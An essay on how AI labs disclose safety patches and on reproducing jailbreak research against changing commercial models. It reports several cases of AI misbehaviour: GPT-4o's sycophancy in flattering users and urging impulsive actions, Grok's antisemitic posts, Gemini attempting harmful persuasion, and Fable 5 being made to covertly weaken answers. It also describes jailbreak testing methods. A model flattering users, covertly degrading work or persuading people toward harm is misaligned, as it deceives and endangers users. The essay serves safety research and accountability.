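Users get more warning when a lab removes a model. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and about two weeks for GPT-4o. OpenAI also sometimes announces new instructions for a model. In January 2026, it told users it had rewritten GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to be more conversational, but the note didn't include the new wording.

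When OpenAI's cyber safeguards are triggered, developers get the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may suspend access when suspicious activity passes "certain thresholds", but doesn't specify them. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer building ordinary business software complained that a warning hadn't identified the prompt or the rule involved, so they didn't know what to avoid next time.

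Anthropic's interface is more specific. The company's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of blocked request: cyber, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals have no category. If a developer has switched on fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model replaced another. That marker can be missing later in the conversation, because for about an hour the system may send new messages straight to the weaker model. A program that checks only for the marker would then not detect the substitution, though the response still names the model.

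These codes report individual blocks, not changes to the classifier behind them, so users have to check other pages to learn about an update. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the biology classifier update in Anthropic's own products to August 6, 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services "to follow." For a time, the same model could therefore have had different biology filters depending on where a customer bought it. The page doesn't explain what changed, but Anthropic's separate post about the update does.

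Google goes further for some less dangerous subjects by letting developers who build on its Gemini models set the blocking threshold for categories such as harassment and hate speech. In September 2024, Google announced that it would stop applying these filters by default to new versions of Gemini. Developers can't switch off certain other protections, such as those for child safety, so the adjustable settings reveal only part of the system.

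### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The release note for April 25 had described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. OpenAI edited the model's instructions late on April 27 as a quick repair and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

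Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI admitting that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Before the release, some expert testers had found that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI promised to say more about future updates. The May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant suggests that this promise has led OpenAI to announce updates more regularly, but has done less to improve its descriptions of how they affect safety.

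In a smaller case in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more content. The update was supposed to change only the length of answers. OpenAI announced the rollback in one sentence and did not say what kind of content was flagged or how much the flagging had increased.

In May 2025, SpaceXAI began publishing Grok's instructions in a public repository after an unauthorized change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Outsiders could then see that the company added a line in July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X.

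xAI's public repository of Grok's instructions showed the exact wording and date of the change, which is more than most release notes offer, but it didn't fully explain why Grok had echoed users' extremist posts. The company later blamed an update to other code that fed into the bot, and said the update had been active for about 16 hours. Published instructions are useful evidence of what a lab asked a model to do, but they leave out the surrounding software, the classifiers and the model's training.

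### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card that one safeguard would be invisible to users. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the Interconnects newsletter, preserves Anthropic's original text, which listed three possible methods for weakening Fable 5's answers. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add a pattern to the model's internal activity that steers its behavior, or train a small number of extra weights. Users could see when the cyber and biology safeguards had passed their request to another model, but a researcher given a deliberately weakened answer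 could mistake it for Fable 5's best work.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. The company acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also said that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that some developers would ignore the ban. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later also cited national security, saying Anthropic didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

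In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one could target fewer requests and produce very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

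Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned" and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible fallback, as it did for other subjects. He also suspected the company was protecting its market position. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

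Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that this figure leaves out most of the harm. Users who know that the model may secretly weaken some answers may suspect sabotage whenever it makes an odd mistake in machine learning work. He thinks a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often would do less harm, because users would know which answers to trust.

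By June 10, Anthropic had reversed the policy. It apologized and told reporters it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason. The restriction on frontier AI development remained. Lambert praised the speed of the change but thought the company had already damaged trust, while Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

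Anthropic updated the system card on June 11 and listed the affected sections in its change log. This is better than silently replacing the text, but the log only summarizes the change, so readers need outside copies such as Lambert's to see the original description. The revised card still describes the hidden version in one place, a section on the model's welfare. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

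Anthropic warned that the visible safeguard might produce more false positives. It has published no before-and-after figures, but by September it listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. This suggests that Anthropic could build a fairly precise visible version within about three months, though it doesn't prove that this version was as precise as the hidden one.

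OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same complaint. After it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its automated checks sent some requests flagged for cyber risk to another model. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI as saying it still planned to add notices about this rerouting to its coding products. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, users could see a notice in the product and the name of the substitute model, GPT-5.2, in the response logs.

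### How much should a lab keep secret?

Some secrecy is reasonable. If a lab announces a jailbreak before blocking it, more people may try to find and use it. If the lab publishes its exact threshold or its new training examples, attackers can look for prompts that fall just outside them. Writing a careful public explanation also takes time, and an urgent patch shouldn't wait for it.

Visible blocks also help attackers, who learn from each one that a particular wording failed. To make testing thousands of prompts more expensive, Anthropic charges for requests blocked under the biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction categories, even if the model hasn't written anything. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked before any output, where false positives are more common. Legitimate users can still see when a safeguard has intervened, but they also pay when their harmless requests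 are blocked in the charged categories.

These concerns don't justify hiding the date of a patch once it is in place. An attacker who uses a jailbreak regularly will notice when it stops working. A business whose coding agent starts failing is less likely to guess the cause and may spend days looking for a fault in its own software. Researchers also need the date to know which safeguards they tested.

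A lab could largely meet both needs by giving notice in two stages. On the day of the patch, it would publish the date, the products and subject area affected, and whether the safeguard had become stricter or looser. After a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, it would add the measured effect on harmless requests and a general description of the attack. It could keep the prompts, training examples and exact threshold secret.

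Anthropic did much of this when it brought back Fable 5. It described the cyber patch and its side effects but did not publish the technique the patch blocked. Anthropic was under unusual pressure to explain itself, but other labs could describe their patches in the same way.

Partial notice works less well for someone whose request the system has just blocked. A developer who complained on OpenAI's forum wanted to know which prompt had caused the warning and what to change, but the same explanation would help an attacker. Naming a broad category, as Anthropic does, is a sensible compromise, and a lab can give more detail to customers it has vetted.

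When a safeguard secretly weakens answers, users need a notice with each affected answer, not just a general notice. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard on the day of release, but users still couldn't tell which answers it affected.

### Do disclosure laws cover a classifier update?

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers largely define that phrase themselves, and each must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report.

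A retrained classifier probably doesn't count, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a classifier is a separate system. Smaller updates to the model itself, such as OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, might not count either. Developers must publish and explain material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Abandoning a whole type of safeguard could be such a change, but routine retraining would normally leave the framework unchanged.

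SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition mostly covers actual harm, such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, so a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it generally wouldn't qualify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering safeguards. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case that those risks are acceptable.

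A classifier update could meet that test if it greatly weakened a protection the company had relied on in its report. Discovering a serious jailbreak could also meet it, even before the company changed anything. A patch that only made the classifier stricter probably wouldn't, even if it blocked many legitimate requests, because the test concerns systemic risk, not service quality.

Even when the code requires an update, companies send the full report to the AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The AI Office might therefore learn that a safeguard has changed without users finding out.

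## Can safety research on a changing model be reproduced?

A safety study of a commercial model describes the system as it was when researchers tested it. Others can try to reproduce the study by running the same tests on the same system, or replicate it on a later version to see whether the finding still holds. A patch usually makes reproduction impossible because the old system is gone. It can also make a correct finding look wrong, because a jailbreak that worked in May and fails in July can't be distinguished by a July test from one that never worked.

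Companies also retire whole models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one version that the company had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version produced a result. The paper also cites a check of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models, in which researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of them.

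These figures cover the whole field, and safety research is probably worse off. Dong and colleagues used the companies' official records to count model retirements, and those records don't show when a lab has retrained a filter around a model that is still available.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. To test safety, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They asked each question plainly, then again with a popular public jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. The table shows how often each snapshot answered directly.

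| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| With the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

A researcher who measured 78% on the March snapshot and a critic who measured 31% on the June one would both have been right. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become harder to jailbreak in general, because both measurements used only one jailbreak, the one with the most votes on a public website. OpenAI may have trained the model against that particular prompt.

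Other parts of the paper drew more attention because many readers took them as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper had measured changes in behavior, which don't imply a loss of ability. One test asked the models whether a number was prime, and the first version of the paper used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really working out the answer. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "not prime".

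The coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues later removed the marks and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues also added 500 non-primes to the number test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two teams tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a small factor, while Chen and colleagues included even numbers and multiples of five, which are much easier to rule out as primes. Two careful teams can therefore disagree about the same snapshot because they chose different test questions, even when no patch has changed the model.

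The objection about behavior and ability matters less for the safety results, because jailbreak tests are meant to measure whether the model gives a harmful answer. But it does limit what a fix can show, since a model that has stopped answering one prompt probably still has the knowledge, and another prompt may bring it out.

Chen and colleagues checked how much a model's answers vary between repeated runs, which many later studies don't do. They ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on a survey of opinion questions, and the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, so random variation doesn't explain most of that change.

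### When the model changes during the study

Researchers can't always compare two fixed snapshots of a model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. One model played the persuader, another played a skeptical person, and a third judged whether the first had attempted persuasion. The Gemini endpoints used in the test (the addresses through which a program reaches a model) changed twice while the team was designing it.

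The team ended up testing three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on March 25, May 6 and June 17, 2025. The May version very often tried to persuade on the most extreme topics, and the researchers reported this to Google. When they tested the June version on August 4, the rate of attempts had fallen by about 50 percentage points on two of those topics, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors.

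Kowal and colleagues credit their report with part of the improvement. They may be right, but Google was already replacing the model every few weeks, and outsiders can't separate the two causes. A skeptic repeating the May tests in August would have found far fewer attempts and might have accused the team of exaggerating. To guard against this, the paper reports each version's release date and the date of the final test.

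A model can also change without getting a new name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with August results on the same benchmark, both run through the API. In August, the model showed about 10 times as many negative behaviors as positive ones in long conversations, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so differences in how the two groups ran the tests are less likely to explain the reversal.

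### The model or the product around it?

Even when a result has clearly changed, the model may not be the cause. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether newer models write more secure code, points out this problem in an earlier study by Elgedawy and colleagues. The earlier study collected 450 programs from nine AI platforms over about 16 months. If the code a platform generates gets safer, the study can't show whether the company improved the model or the instructions and filters around it.

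de Moura and colleagues instead queried 32 models directly and listed a snapshot date for each. They had every model write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, then ran the programs against attacks. Newer models wrote more code that was both working and secure, but the newest proprietary models made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

A later study can narrow an earlier finding without refuting it. Cannavale and colleagues tested three model families and found that security was catching up with functionality in GPT and Claude but not in Llama, the only open-weight family they included. De Moura and colleagues later tested five other open-weight families and found that security was catching up in all five. Cannavale's result for Llama may still be correct, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models in general.

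Direct API access is less helpful for jailbreak research than for research on ordinary coding tasks. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that companies can add guardrails and instructions to an API that users can't see. Jailbreak researchers send the kinds of requests that trigger these additions, while an ordinary coding task may never do so.

These filters also don't always give the same result twice. For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent 360 harmful requests to four models without any jailbreak, 10 times each, and recorded how often each company's filter blocked a request before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's filter blocked every request every time, but some others blocked a request on one run and let the same request through on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's filter blocked 80.6% of attempts on one set of technical biology requests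 and 19.9% on a set about radiological and nuclear weapons. The model itself refused nearly everything that got past the filter.

The variation probably affected only a few requests. Each set contained 36 requests, and every published rate except 19.9% is an exact multiple of one in 36, which would be unlikely unless the systems treated most requests the same way all 10 times. Jailbreaks may be more likely than plain requests to get inconsistent treatment, because disguising a request to lower its score may only just bring it under the threshold.

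One failed jailbreak attempt is poor evidence of a patch. If a filter blocks a prompt half the time, a researcher who tries the prompt twice has a 25% chance of seeing it work the first time and fail the second, even though nothing has changed.

### Moving baselines

Labs' own scores are also hard to compare over time. Each OpenAI system card lists the new model's scores next to those of older models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says the older models' scores come from recent snapshots and may differ from the ones it first published. OpenAI also changes its policies, test questions and graders over time, and warns that scores from elsewhere generally aren't comparable with those in the card.

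Suppose a card in January gives model A a safety score of 90%. In July, a new card gives model B 93% and the latest snapshot of model A 94%. B looks safer than A if readers use A's January score, but less safe if they use the July one. They can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI made A safer or just changed the grader.

Comparing against the latest snapshot makes sense for a customer choosing between the two models in July. It is less useful for a researcher studying how safety has changed over several years, because that requires at least one measurement that stays fixed.

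OpenAI has had trouble checking its own safety forecasts. Before a release, it has the new model answer a sample of past conversations to forecast how often the model will break OpenAI's policies. It published such forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it had real usage data to check them against, it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison.

A lab could avoid much of this confusion by reporting the old score, the new score and the model snapshot tested for each. When it changes a grader, it could also regrade the saved answers from earlier tests. OpenAI did part of this in August 2026, when it listed separate scores for the original GPT-5.5 Instant and its updates.

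### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Small differences between versions are hard to measure. Suppose a jailbreak's true attack success rate is 2% on one version and 4% on the next. For someone misusing the model at scale, this doubles the number of harmful answers. The number of prompts needed per version to detect the difference is approximately:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

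Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rates were p₁ and p₂, the test would detect the difference 80% of the time. With rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140.

| Change in success rate | Prompts needed per version |
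|---|---|
| 78% to 31% (GPT-4 with the 2023 jailbreak) | About 17 |
| 2% to 8% (GPT-3.5, asked plainly) | About 210 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |

Chen and colleagues' 100 questions were more than enough to show that GPT-4 had changed, but too few to be confident that GPT-3.5 had, because its rise came from a net change of six answers. The formula assumes a separate set of prompts for each version. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts on both, which usually reduces the number needed because the difficulty of the prompts doesn't vary between the two tests.

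Grading errors increase the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between versions. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. With those error rates, true jailbreak success rates of 2% and 4% would be measured as about 3.8% and 5.3%, and detecting the difference would take about 3,100 prompts per version. A second team using a different judge could also get a different rate from the same answers.

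Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six versions of each of 30 questions but treats them as 30 independent items, not 180. Suppose a team writes 190 questions in six versions each, for a total of 1,140 prompts. If the answers to different versions of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts provide only about as much information as 326 independent ones (1,140 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5)).

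*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) provides a real example of this noise. Naik tested several models repeatedly between April 10 and May 22, 2026, drawing a new sample of 400 attack prompts each time. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 4.00% to 7.50%. Chance alone could explain that range without any change in the model's safety, because a constant true rate of 6% would usually produce results between 3.7% and 8.3%.

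Between April 12 and April 14, the rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 7.50% to 4.25%, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also fell by nearly half or more. The April 14 prompts were probably easier to refuse, since two competing companies are unlikely to have made such similar improvements in the same two days. Someone testing only Opus 4.6 might have concluded that Anthropic had patched it.

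Researchers can also be too quick to report that nothing has changed. If two versions each score 2% on 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could have almost doubled. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. He also recommends a null test, in which researchers compare two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance.

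### What a safety study should record

Keeping good records is the easiest way to deal with a changing model. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on a materials science task and found that the error jumped within a day. Because the researchers knew the dates of their tests, they could match the jump to a change OpenAI had made to the endpoint on November 20, 2024.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that covers the exact version of each model, where the researchers accessed it, whether the company still offers it, how others could replicate the work after it is retired, and what the tests cost. A jailbreak study needs more detail, because it also tests the safeguards:

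- The date of every run, and which model answered, since a fallback can send a request to a different one.
- The product or API used, the type of account, and any system message.
- The reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.
- The number of attempts per prompt, and how many the system blocked before the model began to answer.
- The judge's version and instructions, its measured error rates, and all the original answers.

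Results can depend heavily on whether a model's reasoning is turned on. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved no worse than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behavior got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. A second team that used the other setting could therefore report a large change in a model that hadn't changed. Kaplan tested only two small open models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in commercial ones.

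Records let researchers check parts of a study after the system is gone, though they can't bring the system back. If a team keeps the model's answers, for example, others can grade them again with a better judge. Answers that contain dangerous information would have to be available only to vetted reviewers.

### Rerunning control prompts

Researchers can also send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and watch for changes in the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this using few tokens. The method finds prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to choose either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift those odds, so a monitor only needs to count how often each word appears. The paper demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints.

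*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of additional training. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach supplied these probabilities.

Both methods are good at detecting changes to the model itself, but they could miss a typical jailbreak patch. If a lab retrains only a classifier, the model will answer harmless test prompts as before. Safety researchers therefore need control prompts that the safeguards might act on, including old jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless questions on sensitive subjects. But if they send these every week, the lab may ban their account or use the prompts to train its next classifier.

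Control prompts are most useful when researchers run them on the same day as the main test. If the controls give the same results as in the original study but the jailbreak no longer works, the lab has probably blocked something specific to that jailbreak. If the control results have also changed, the whole system may be different.

### Keeping old versions available

To reproduce a study of a closed model exactly, researchers need the old model with its old safeguards. A dated snapshot provides only the weights, so the lab would also have to keep the classifiers, thresholds and instructions from the time of the study. Labs can do this, at least for a while. Anthropic says government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from both before and after the June patch.

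Labs have reasons not to offer old model versions to everyone. According to Dong and colleagues, the cost of keeping models available grows with the number of models a company serves. Public access to an unpatched version would also let attackers keep using jailbreaks that no longer work on the current one. A lab could reduce both problems by storing old versions and running them only when vetted researchers ask. That access could help settle disputes such as whether Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

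If a jailbreak fails on the full product, researchers can retest it with the lab's filters turned off to see whether the filters stopped it or the model resists it without them. The UK AI Security Institute has had this kind of access, but most academics haven't. Results obtained without filters don't show what an ordinary user could get from the product, so researchers need to report results both with and without them.

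Open-weight models are the easiest to preserve because anyone can save a copy of the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cautions that a developer can still update or withdraw such a model, so researchers should keep their own copy rather than rely on a company to host it. Hosted models can disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study whose tests ended on June 11, 2026. By August 17, the provider had withdrawn 10 of the 15 models named in the study.

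A replication on an open model can show that a type of attack works and let others study why. It can't confirm that the attack worked on Claude or ChatGPT on a given day, because the open model doesn't have those products' safeguards. The open models researchers use also tend to be small (the median was 8 billion parameters in the papers Dong and colleagues examined), so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems.

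Nobody can fully reproduce a jailbreak study of a closed model without the old system, which only the labs can provide. Every team can keep good records and run control prompts now, without a lab's permission.

### When a jailbreak stops working after disclosure

Suppose a team reports a jailbreak that worked on 40 of 100 harmful requests. The lab announces a fix, and a second team then gets no harmful answers in 100 attempts. If both teams used the same method, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the second result doesn't show that the first team was wrong, because the first team reported the jailbreak so that the lab would stop it.

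To find out what happened, the second team could try more than the reported prompt.

| What the second team finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reported prompt fails, but reworded versions work | The lab blocked that wording |
| Reworded versions fail too, but unrelated jailbreaks still work | The lab fixed that technique |
| Unrelated jailbreaks that used to work also fail | The lab made a broader change, such as a new model or classifier |
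| The reported prompt also fails on the old system | The original result was wrong, or the second team ran the test differently |

Only the last of these results would count against the original study, and getting it requires access to the old system. Without that access, the best evidence is the system's answers that the first team saved. If those answers contain the harmful material, the jailbreak worked at the time.

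Researchers can also compare companies. If an attack stops working only at the company that received the report, the report probably contributed to the change. This comparison wouldn't have been possible for the Gemini persuasion study, because Kowal and colleagues had sent an early version to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both newly released, made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics. Either company might have responded to the report, or its new model might have been safer anyway.

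A study's general finding can also hold after its numbers are out of date. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with seriously harmful acts but tried to persuade someone else to support such acts in 59 of 100 cases. Google's improvements to Gemini don't change the broader finding that a lab can train a model to refuse one kind of request and overlook a closely related one. Researchers can test that on any new model without the original system.

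A lab may patch its system within days of learning about a jailbreak, so researchers have a reason to finish their measurements, including repeated runs and control prompts, before disclosing it. But while they wait, anyone else who finds the jailbreak can use it, and even a short delay would be hard to justify if the jailbreak gets the system to help with a biological weapon. Labs could remove this conflict by promising that anyone who reports a jailbreak can keep testing the unpatched system privately after the fix.
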